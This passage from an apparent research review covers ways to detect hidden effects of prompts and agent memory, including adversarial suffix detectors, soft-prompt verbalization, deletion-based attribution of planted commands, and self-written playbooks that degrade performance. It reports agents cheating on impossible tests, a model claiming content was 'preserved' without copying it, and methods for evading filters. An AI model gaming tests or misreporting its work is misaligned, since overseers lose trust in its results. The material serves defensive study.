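The total stays near zero if Z alternates between +0.5 and −0.5, but reaches 10 if Z is +0.5 for 20 tokens in a row. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, and it estimates that the suffix starts where the total was last zero.

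The detector ranked attacks above harmless prompts 88% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.82. The best of the older filters that measure perplexity in short windows scored 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.67 that flagging every prompt would score in this test. About 80% of the detector's alarms fell inside the suffix.

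The detector is designed for prompts that switch from a normal request to an optimized suffix. A paraphrased story about a walk has no such switch, since each sentence is an ordinary paraphrase. An alarm from either kind of detector shows only that a text is unusual.

### Asking the model to put a soft prompt into words

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), the method that Hu and colleagues developed, goes further and produces a readable description of an effect. It starts from a dataset, such as the number sequences that Qwen2.5-7B wrote under a system prompt telling it to love cats. The goal is the same as GCG's was on this data, to find a system prompt that makes the sequences as probable as possible. SALVE works as follows:

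1. Train a soft prompt of 128 vectors on 10,000 sequences, with the model's weights frozen. The vectors take the place of the system prompt.
2. Leave the soft prompt in place and ask the model to repeat its system prompt. There is no text to repeat, so the model has to put the effect of the vectors into words.
3. Sample 64 possible first sentences in this way.
4. Use each one as a real system prompt and measure the loss on 256 of the sequences.
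5. Keep the best four, sample 16 continuations of each, and score them as before.
6. Stop after 12 rounds and return the prompt with the lowest loss from any round.

Steps 3 to 6 use a search because a single answer from the model is unreliable. It is often just "You are a helpful assistant" or a repeat of the user's request. Building the prompt sentence by sentence works because the loss of the opening sentences generally predicts the loss of the full prompt. Hu and colleagues note that researchers don't have a good understanding of why models can describe soft prompts at all.

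The comparison of SALVE with other methods used data from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. GBDA, one of the alternatives, learns a probability for every token at every position and draws prompts from those probabilities. LARGO, like SALVE, asks the model to describe a soft prompt, but it uses the answer as the starting point for training the next soft prompt.

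| Prompt | Loss | Runs whose prompt names the animal | Answers naming the animal as favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| The original | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| OPRO, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the candidates | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
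| SALVE without the sentence-by-sentence search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

SALVE's prompt for the cat data begins by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". Asking the model to describe the soft prompt is the most important step, since LARGO and the simpler version of SALVE did nearly as well. OPRO's prompts were readable but generic. One told the model to be "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which describes the visible task but not the hidden preference.

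GBDA's gibberish prompts achieved 63% of the original prompt's improvement in loss and LARGO's plain English prompts achieved 69%, so they fit the data almost equally well. But the model named the right animal in only 9% of its answers with GBDA's prompts, compared with 80% with LARGO's. An unreadable prompt can therefore fit data without giving the model the trait that shaped the data, perhaps by reproducing other regularities in the numbers.

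GBDA's prompts for the cat data made the model name cats only 4% of the time, even though the best of them contains the fragments "Animals likes" and "mentally loving", which a reader might take as a sign of a hidden love of animals.

### When the description is weak or wrong

GCG's gibberish prompts did better when the instruction was visible in the data. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a system prompt that allowed only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. OPRO now found the rule in all five runs, and GCG's prompts mentioned the digits in four of five. The best GCG prompt included "digitsUseONLY" shortly before a 6 and a 7. With GCG's prompts, 78% of the model's numbers followed the rule, compared with 99% with SALVE's.

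SALVE was much less reliable in another experiment, where Hu and colleagues created the model's preference by adding a learned vector to its internal state instead of using a prompt. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the preferred animal. In 36 others, the search found such a prompt, but SALVE returned another that fit the data better. A short text may not be able to express everything such a vector does, in which case a generic description can fit better than the correct one.

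A fluent description can also be wrong. LARGO's best prompt for the owl data described an assistant inspired by "the beauty and elegance of cats". A reviewer who didn't know the answer was owls would have no reason to doubt this description, although testing the prompt on the model would show that the prompt made it favor cats.

Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on a real dataset of 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers for training chat models. They picked out 25,000 pairs that subtly favored flattering the user and 25,000 that subtly favored malice. One prompt SALVE produced from the flattery data promised only compliments, then added "I'm very judgmental about carbs". A language model read SALVE's prompts and guessed how training on the data would change a model. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that led to mostly correct guesses, while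 prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

SALVE can find a trait that ordinary training fails to pass on. It identified the preferred animal in data from two Llama models, even though students trained on that data in the usual way hardly changed. When Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt during training and testing, the students did pick up the preference, which suggests that SALVE's result was not a false alarm.

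### Why SALVE can't simply explain a suspicious prompt

SALVE describes a dataset, so a reviewer who has only a suspicious prompt, as is usual, could run the model with it on many questions and give SALVE the answers. Hu and colleagues didn't test this. It seems most promising for a nonsense prompt with a broad effect, because a readable prompt with a similar effect may exist.

The search would probably help less with the story about a walk. The story changes the answer to a particular moral question, so the collected answers would need to include one to that question. Even then, the story itself is the prompt that best fits the answers, so a perfect search would return a text the reviewer can already read without seeing its effect.

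### Deleting parts of the context

A more direct way to study a given prompt is to remove parts of it and see what changes. The simplest version, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the cost by deleting many sentences at once. Their program removes a random selection of sentences, records the log-odds of the original answer, repeats this with other selections, and fits the formula

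predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where d is the number of sentences, vⱼ is 1 if sentence j stayed in and 0 if it was deleted, and wⱼ is that sentence's estimated contribution. In one example, ContextCite needed only 32 runs of the model for a context of 98 sentences.

Ordinary fitting can't determine 98 contributions from 32 measurements. ContextCite gets around this by adding a penalty for large contributions,

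total error = squared prediction errors + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

which sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a model's statement usually depends on just a few sentences. It also suits the search for hidden commands. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a command in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part more than 95% of the time, including commands that came from an optimizer. A reviewer doesn't have to understand such a command to find and delete it.

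Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, for example by running the deletions on a smaller model, although the results then match the original model less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a function that uses the model's attention to predict the effects of deletions. The function is trained only once, so each new text takes little extra computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simply averaging the attention worked fairly well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention needs this calibration.

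### Why deletions miss many weak cues

Deleting one part at a time can miss a strong effect. If a web page contains the same hidden command twice, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, because the other still works. ContextCite can handle this case better, since some of its random selections remove both copies.

The other problem is that an effect can be spread over many small parts. Suppose a story of 20 sentences raises the probability of "yes" from 6% to 99.93%, and each sentence adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Undoing all 20 would bring the probability back to 6%, but undoing one lowers it only to 99.88%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if deleting it changes the probability of the answer by at least a factor of two, and no sentence in this story comes close to that.

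Exact probabilities make it possible to measure a change from 99.93% to 99.88%, but someone who sees only a commercial model's answers would need tens of thousands of answers for each version. ContextCite's penalty also tends to set such small contributions to zero, especially with few runs. Boix-Adsera and Tessler, who wanted to measure these small contributions, used 12,000 runs to estimate 200 of them.

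Removing larger stretches of a prompt helps only if the test includes the stretches that matter. Pratap and colleagues deleted up to half of each jailbreak prompt from the end, 198 tokens on average, and the attack success rate was 13.16% at all three lengths they tried. They conclude that the attack doesn't depend on any single stretch of the prompt. But because they deleted only from the end, the first half could still contain everything that makes the attack work.

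### Rewording the whole text

Paraphrasing changes the whole text at once, so it is better suited to effects that depend on many small wording choices. An effect that disappears after rewording probably depended on the exact words, while one that survives probably comes from the content, which a reader is more likely to notice.

The tests on Gemini fit this pattern. They compared random-token attacks with attacks from TAP, a method that writes natural language and so can persuade through meaning without needing particular words. When another model paraphrased the emails before Gemini 1.5 Flash read them, the success rate of random-token attacks fell from 84% to 0%, while that of TAP attacks fell from 82% to 40%. On Gemini 2.0, where the attackers could optimize against the paraphrasing step, the best random-token attack succeeded 5% of the time and the best TAP attack 95%.

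But changing a text can itself affect how a model responds. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote on the outcomes. With one small model, Phi-4, it raised the jailbreaks' success rate from 24% to 38%. They suspect that the typos weakened the model's refusals without changing the request's meaning. So a different answer after rewording is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the original contained a hidden cue. Comparing the text with many paraphrases instead of one would make it easier to rule out an accidental effect of the rewording.

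### Running the model with and without the text

The most direct method is to ask the model the same questions with and without the text and compare the answers. This works for nonsense, ordinary prose and effects spread over many cues, because it doesn't depend on what the text looks like. Researchers have used it in randomized trials of the notes that AI agents keep.

The comparison needs a suitable control because almost any added text shifts a model's answers a little. In *Thought Virus*, conversations about random numbers also made models name lions more often. For a suspicious story, a good control would be a large set of paraphrases of it. The most extreme prompts in *Model Hypnosis* would stand out against such a control, because each was roughly five standard deviations from the middle.

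Finding rare behavior takes many answers. If a behavior never appears in n answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers to each question. Testing many questions also produces false alarms. With 1,000 questions and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would show a significant difference even if the text did nothing. A reviewer therefore has to repeat the test on those questions with new answers.

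The main weakness of the comparison is that it finds only the effects someone tests for. A reviewer who asks about politics, medicine and favorite animals would not learn that a story changes the model's view on causing one harm to prevent five. Looking inside the model doesn't remove this problem, because differences in its internal activations can show that a prompt is nonsense without showing its effect, and the refusal signal helps only with harmful requests.

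Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, address the same problem for training data. Their method, STIFLE, looks for a trait that nobody has named. A model with the trait writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the base model on each. The weight changes that teach a skill should differ from task to task, while those that pass on the trait should be much the same across copies.

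STIFLE therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change between tasks. For example, a skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 would score 0.4, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.1 would score 10. The researchers strengthen the highest-scoring direction and read what the model writes. In their experiments, the model began to mention the hidden favorite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

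A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so STIFLE has nothing to compare. A reviewer could create weight changes by having a model do several tasks under the suspicious prompt and training copies of the model on its outputs. Egan and colleagues made their test data in much this way, using system prompts that openly expressed a love of an animal. The method would still miss an effect that appears on only one kind of question, because STIFLE finds a trait by its consistency across tasks.

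## Agents misjudge the notes they write for themselves

Some AI agents write down lessons from past tasks, decide which ones seem useful and reread them before later tasks. They usually don't check the notes' effect by running the model with and without them. Although the notes are in plain language and the model that judges them is often the one that wrote them, some agents do far worse with their notes than without them.

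### How a self-written memory works

An agent with a self-written memory works in a loop. It attempts some tasks, and a language model reads the record of each attempt and adds short lessons to a playbook. The model then judges which lessons help, and some or all of the playbook goes into the prompt for later tasks. The model's weights don't change, so anything the agent learns has to be stored in the playbook.

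*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, a system that adds lessons to a playbook one at a time. It gives a language model three roles. The Generator does the task, the Reflector works out what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns those findings into short entries. An ordinary program adds the entries to the playbook and merges near-duplicates without changing the rest of the text. Each entry has counters for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful.

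In an example from ACE's prompts, an agent counting playlists checks only the first ten pages of results, and the lesson is to keep requesting pages until one is empty. Playbooks of such lessons raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.4 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to do everyday tasks in email, payment and music apps.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model rewrites its whole memory at each update. The model doesn't see the correct answers, so it has to decide for itself which attempts succeeded. For a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o, an older model, stored a short program that tries every combination, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty method can spread in the same way. They also saw the model write only that the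 previous content was "preserved" instead of copying it out.

### A memory that collapsed

Zhang and colleagues report an extreme case of such a loss, from Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the memory had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% without any memory.

Rewriting is sometimes less harmful. When Zhang and colleagues made ACE rewrite its whole playbook, it completed 67.3% of the standard AppWorld tasks, compared with 76.2% when it only added lessons. Rewriting removed most, but not all, of ACE's advantage over an agent with no playbook.

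In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), eight agents played a small game with hidden rules one after another, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. They learned less than a single agent that kept its full history. Letting each writer read the complete record of earlier rounds, with notes still limited to 300 characters, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of the loss in those games therefore came from summarizing earlier summaries.

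A reviewer would notice a memory that shrank to 122 tokens. Harmful lessons in a memory of normal length are much harder to spot.

### One procedure, very different playbooks

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE in 11 setups and Dynamic Cheatsheet in eight, using three open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. The benchmarks were AppWorld, WebShop (finding and buying a described product) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). On AppWorld, ACE's Reflector received either the result of every check or only whether the attempt had passed.

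In each setup, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks, taken in a different order each time. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the ACE playbooks on new tasks.

| Model and benchmark | No playbook | First playbook | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld with every check shown | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
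| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld with pass or fail only | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld with pass or fail only | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |

The worst playbook lowered the score by 69.6 points. Pham and colleagues call a playbook harmful if it lowers the score by more than 5 points compared with no playbook, because repeating an evaluation never moved a score by more than that. Of the first ACE playbooks from each of the 11 setups, five helped, two made little difference and four were harmful. The second row shows the biggest problem for anyone relying on such a memory, since the same procedure produced one helpful playbook and two harmful ones.

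ACE adds lessons instead of rewriting them, but its playbooks still lowered scores on average. In the eight combinations of model, benchmark and feedback that both systems share, complete playbooks averaged 51.6 with ACE and 61.3 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, compared with 53.8 for no playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet was also unstable. On WebShop with the smallest model, one of its playbooks raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0.

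*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with two other memory systems tested on web-browsing tasks. One of them, ReasoningBank, raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard. It lowered the rate by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled.

### A sensible-looking rule

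In one playbook written with pass-or-fail feedback, Qwen3.8-27B instructed the agent to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal" as the answer when finishing a task. This reasonable lesson can make an attempt fail, because many AppWorld tasks require only an action, such as deleting messages, and should be finished without an answer.

The rule was one of 14 related lessons that made up the playbook's most harmful block. With this block in the prompt, the agent answered 69.0% of the tasks that expected no answer, compared with 37.5% without it. Pham and colleagues estimate that the block lowered success by 31.8 points.

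The Reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The rule governs the last step of every task, so it collected tags throughout. The Reflector saw the agent follow the rule but had no attempts without it for comparison. It also couldn't see which check had failed, so it had to guess what the checker tested when it wrote rules. When it could see the individual checks, it produced three playbooks without such a rule, but two of them were still harmful.

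This rule's effect is easy to explain afterwards, unlike that of a gibberish prompt. The AppWorld prompt printed with ACE already includes an instruction to leave out the answer when a task doesn't need one, as many don't. Pham and colleagues took their prompt from ACE's code, so anyone who compared the rule with the prompt could have noticed the contradiction, though they probably couldn't have predicted how much harm it would do.

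All the judges in these experiments were language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that because a playbook is readable, experts could remove incorrect lessons from it, but they didn't test how well experts would find them. Ye and colleagues read memories by hand after seeing the poor results, and found recommendations to use programming interfaces in an environment where the agent could only operate a browser. The advice is sound in general, so a reader needs to know the environment to see that it doesn't apply.

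The experiments also measured only task success. They give no evidence that such notes change an agent's goals.

### How far the agent's judgment can be trusted

Across 81 blocks of ACE lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effect was only 0.21. In four setups, the first playbook was harmful. Pham and colleagues used the tags to cut each one to 40% of its length, but three were still harmful.

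The tags were sometimes right. On WebShop, Qwen3.5-9B gave its most harmful block 586 harmful tags and 133 helpful ones, but ACE never removed lessons, so the block stayed in the prompt. Gemma's tags were much worse. On AppWorld, it gave its three harmful blocks 2,363 helpful tags and two harmful ones in total.

A model that knows how an attempt ended can still draw the wrong lesson from it, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 recent models. Each model wrote a lesson from a scripted run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. The session could also see both tools' full track records. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time when its prompt included the lesson, compared with 0.4% when the prompt included an irrelevant note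 instead.

Most of this effect came from cases where the record omitted whether failures were independent, so an agent could reasonably suspect a lasting fault. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly showed the effect, but it was small or absent in GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and three Claude 5.5 models.

Instructions that agents write before starting a task can also make them perform worse. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions for a type of task. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills that people had selected raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same setups. Some self-written skills were confidently wrong, but others lowered success only because writing them took effort away from the task.

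Models can write better instructions when a program optimizes them. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% of tasks without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote itself, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with automatically optimized skills.

Researchers can miss such problems if they write an agent's memories for it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of an earlier task was out of date. The agents succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, but 88% of the time when given a hand-written history that included a step to check the result. They usually copied that step from the hand-written history, but seldom took it after their own earlier attempts.

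### Measuring lessons by leaving them out at random

Pham and colleagues propose replacing the agent's judgment with a randomized experiment:

1. Sort a playbook's lessons by topic into eight blocks.
2. Before each attempt at a practice task, flip a coin for every block to decide whether to include it.
3. Estimate each block's effect from the results.
4. Keep the blocks that helped, starting with the best, up to 40% of the playbook's original length.
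5. Do this for all three playbooks. Then test the three shortened versions, the three originals and no playbook on fresh attempts, and use whichever scores best.

The estimate in step 3 is a difference in means:

effect of a block = average success with the block − average success without it.

Because the coin flips are independent of the task and of one another, the attempts with and without a block are otherwise alike on average. The calculation also adjusts for the difficulty of each task. Blocks can interact, and a block's estimated effect is an average over whatever else was in the prompt. If a block adds 10 points only when a second block is present, its estimated effect is 5 points. ContextCite similarly deletes random parts of a context, but it measures the probability of one answer instead of task success.

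Every attempt provides information about all eight blocks, so the variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/n, where n is the number of attempts and σ² is the variance of success after allowing for task difficulty. AppWorld had 684 attempts, and σ² is at most about 0.25 when each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the standard error is at most about 4 percentage points. Most single lessons have effects too small to detect at that precision, so the method tests them in groups.

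| What the agent reads | Average score over all 19 setups |
|---|---|
| The winner from step 5 | 66.9 |
| The best complete playbook, or none, chosen by practice score | 66.4 |
| One playbook with only its best measured blocks | 61.6 |
| One complete playbook | 55.5 |
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Lessons chosen by the agent's own judgment | 53.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply measuring success, because testing three complete playbooks and keeping the best, or none, does almost as well as the full method. Removing blocks matters more when every available playbook is harmful. The first playbook in the table's third row for Qwen3.8-27B scored 31.2 as written and 81.0 after the method cut it to 8% of its length.

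Measurement also has limits. The full method takes 3.3 to 4.1 times as many attempts as growing and pruning one playbook, and the practice tasks must resemble the real ones. In two Dynamic Cheatsheet setups, the agent scored lower with the chosen playbook than with no playbook, by as much as 7.1 points, largely because the practice tasks differed from the final test. The method also needs a reliable measure of success. When Pham and colleagues let a language model judge whether the agent had reached its goal, the method failed with both Qwen models on AppWorld with pass-or-fail feedback.

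Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each lesson before it enters the agent's memory. Their program tries the lesson on tasks where it should help, similar-looking tasks where it might not apply, and tasks the agent already solves. The program stores the lesson only if it helps enough on the first group and does little harm on the other two. With this test, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful.

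Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did the most damage and could often be narrowed without losing their benefit. So if a lesson helps in some cases but fails in others, their program tries once to limit when it applies. The rule about answers would probably have been harmless if it had covered only requests for information.

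## Whether agent memory could drift toward opaque text

An agent that writes lessons, tries them and keeps the ones that seem to work is in effect a slow prompt optimizer. Faster optimizers have ended up with broken phrases, or with readable prose that worked for no visible reason, so an agent's notes might go the same way without anyone intending it. No one appears to have reported a case so far. The argument that it could happen rests on three conditions:

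1. Selection: notes stay in memory because of the results they bring, whatever they say.
2. Reach: the process that edits the notes can produce opaque text.
3. Survival: no later step removes or rewords that text.

Agent memory drifts toward opaque text only if selection, reach and survival are all present. An odd note can appear by chance, but without selection nothing makes it spread. If the changes made to notes never reach opaque text, selection only produces better lessons in plain language. Opaque text also has to survive rewriting, or the next rewrite will remove what the previous round found.

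### Four kinds of memory

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours without giving them a task. Every hour the agents lost their context and kept only their files. The memory files grew at a roughly steady rate, and the agents rarely deleted anything. An agent that keeps nearly all its notes isn't selecting them by their results, so a strangely worded note is no more likely to last than a plain one.

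Other agents keep notes that have helped before. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, studied agents that attempt the same machine-learning problem 50 or 100 times and write lessons along the way. In one version, a lesson can be promoted to a standing rule in every later prompt, but only if it contributed to at least one improvement. In another, the program deletes any lesson that the agent hasn't picked for five attempts in a row. Performance rose by an average of 3.0% with promotion and 4.1% with deletion. Both steps only select among lessons that a language model has already written, without changing their wording. The agents also started with an empty library for each problem, which left little time for drift.

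Pruning and compression change the wording, and a program that deletes single tokens can reach gibberish, as PromptQuine did. But agents usually leave the editing to a language model. In *EFFICIENTSKILL* (Shah, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 first repaired a set of instructions until it worked well and then shortened it. The main conditions for accepting a shorter version were that the agent's accuracy stayed at 90% or more of its earlier level and that the agent wrote at least 5% fewer tokens. The instructions lost 20% to 59% of their words. One set, for simulated household tasks, shrank from 1,175 words to 500 while the success rate rose from 88.9% to 93.2%. A phrase that made the agent terse for no visible reason could also pass this test, but the editor was still writing instructions in prose.

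The last kind of memory comes from a model trained to write it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, instead of hand-written rules, to decide what stays in an agent's context. Selection is strongest in this kind of memory because training changes the model's weights to favor whatever text earned a reward.

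| Kind of memory | Selection by results | Reach | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only added | Almost none | Only what the model happens to write | High, since little gets deleted |
| Playbook selected by score | Yes, but on noisy scores | Readable text with hidden effects | High if entries stay word for word |
| Notes pruned or compressed | Often, by score or length | Gibberish if a program deletes tokens, otherwise mostly prose | Low if a model rewrites everything each time |
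| Notes from a trained writer | Strong | Unreadable text, in principle | Depends on what else the training rewards |

### How far selection can go

A rough calculation suggests that picking notes by their results falls well short of a deliberate search. The calculation is illustrative and not based on measurements of any agent. Suppose that notes differ at random in how strongly they push some behavior, and that their effects follow a bell curve. The strongest of 24 notes will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the strongest of 1,000 about 3.2. The directed search in *Model Hypnosis* reached roughly 5 in each direction.

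Noise reduces the gain further. If the real effects of notes have a standard deviation of s, and the error in measuring them has a standard deviation of e, then picking the note with the highest measured score brings an average real gain of

gain = m × s² / √(s² + e²),

where m is the 1.9 or 3.2 from above. With s = 2 percentage points of task success and e = 4, the best-looking of 24 notes is really only about 1.7 points better than average. With perfect measurement, the gain would be nearly 4.

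Repeated small changes could alter a note much more than a single choice could. For example, suppose a note has 20 sentences, each with a better and a worse wording, and a program rewords one random sentence per round, keeping the change only if it helps. If half the sentences start with the better wording, it takes about 60 rounds on average for all 20 to have it. This assumes that the program can measure whether each change helped.

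Suppose rewording a lesson in memory raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 51%. With n attempts per version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), so each version needs 20,000 attempts for the one-point gain to equal two standard errors. A single agent that tries each version on a few dozen tasks would choose between them mostly by chance. A company whose agents share one memory and complete millions of tasks could measure the gain, so drift through selection is more plausible for shared memories than for private ones.

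### Shorthand that models can read

Language models can, if asked, write memory that people struggle to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models to compress documents for other models and ignore human readers. The compressed text mixed several languages with symbols, arrows and emoji. Measured with eight language models, its perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the original. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed text than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate.

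This text is a dense shorthand. Unlike an adversarial suffix, it gets its effect from its meaning. Models from other companies could usually read it, so a reviewer could ask one of them to translate it into plain English. A perplexity filter might miss it, though, because its perplexity was between 109 and 301, while most strings from gradient search score above 1,000.

In a test of agent memory, the shorthand was only slightly better than an ordinary summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.8% of the questions correctly with the full conversations, 62.5% with shorthand, and 61.1% with a plain summary of about the same length. An agent would have trouble detecting such a small advantage, so results alone are unlikely to push its notes toward such shorthand at this length. On long documents, Zhu and colleagues found that plain summaries lost accuracy faster than shorthand as compression increased,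 so a very tight memory limit would favor shorthand more.

### Training a model to write memory

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that reads a long stream of text and keeps updating a short summary. A separate agent, whose weights stay fixed, works from the summary. The agent's success becomes known only at the end of a long task, which makes it hard to tell which update helped. Jeong and colleagues therefore also reward each update for how much the summary helps another model predict what the agent will need:

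reward = ln p(target | summary) − ln p(target).

For example, if that model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 without the summary and 0.6 with it, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8.

They argue that, with this reward alone, the writer could score well by inventing plausible text that points to the right answer but has no basis in what it read. They therefore add a second reward for how much the new summary reveals about the previous summary and the latest input. This is meant to prevent readable but false summaries, which a reviewer can catch only by checking them against the original records.

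Neither reward favors readable text for its own sake. Keeping the agent fixed provides some protection, since the summary has to work for a model that never learned a private code. But RLPrompt also optimized prompts for a fixed model, and the results were still ungrammatical. However, RLPrompt's small network had to learn from rewards which tokens to choose, while a language model that writes memory starts out writing fluent sentences.

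Other trained writers have different goals. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of an agent's history and rewards summaries that help a model restore them, so task results do not affect which summaries are selected. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a summarizer to keep what a problem-solving model still needs and add nothing of its own. In *BetaMem* (2026), new entries must follow the memory store's rules, which can catch a misformatted date but probably not a strange phrase in a valid field. No one appears to have reported that a trained writer's notes became unreadable.

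### Language drift in trained models

Reinforcement learning has made other kinds of text harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) traces the research back to small agents that learned to communicate from scratch. Mordatch and Abbeel reported in 2018 that such agents, rewarded only for reaching their goals, invented a simple code out of abstract symbols. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues found that some words changed meaning when they trained language models to play games in which one model describes something and the other has to identify it.

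More recent examples come from the reasoning that models write before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. Jose found in 2025 that several leading models sometimes wrote illegible passages in otherwise sound reasoning, and that removing those passages made the answers considerably worse.

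Sullivan and Koller prove that when a reward depends only on the final answer, language drift has no upper limit, whereas it does have one when a model learns to imitate a fixed set of texts. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. These results say less about readability than they seem to, because of how the proofs define drift:

drift = average KL divergence from human text to the model's text.

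This number becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something a person might write. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that always gave the right answer in perfect English would count as having drifted very far. The proofs therefore don't show that a model must become less readable to perform well.

Their experiments measure readability more directly. They trained three small models on school mathematics, once with reinforcement learning and once by imitating written solutions. Other models then read part of each solution, without seeing the question, and guessed the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference, perhaps because it could already solve many of the problems and didn't have to learn anything new. Because imitation may have made the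 solutions clearer, the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning made them harder to read than they were before training.

The results carry over to memory only partly. When a model reasons, it both writes the text and uses it, and training changes both abilities together, whereas *MaxIM* trains only the writer. Drift toward unreadable text would be most plausible if a company trained one model to write notes and use them later, and rewarded it only for finishing the task.

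### Readable notes are the likelier risk

Agent memory seems more likely to drift toward readable notes with hidden effects than toward nonsense. Language models write and edit most of it, and they rarely produce nonsense unless asked. But every ordinary rewording may slightly change the behavior of the model that reads the notes, as the paraphrased story about a walk did. Selecting notes by score could then keep a wording that helps for reasons nobody sees.

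Selecting notes by score puts no direct pressure on an agent's goals, so a hidden effect on goals would persist only if it improved the score or happened to be in a note that scored well. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that improved the score. Over ten sessions, agents repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do, and kept a note on how to do it. They then attempted tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but raised that of Claude Fable 5 only from 18% to 19%. A program that selected notes by the share of tests passed would have kept the notes that led to cheating.

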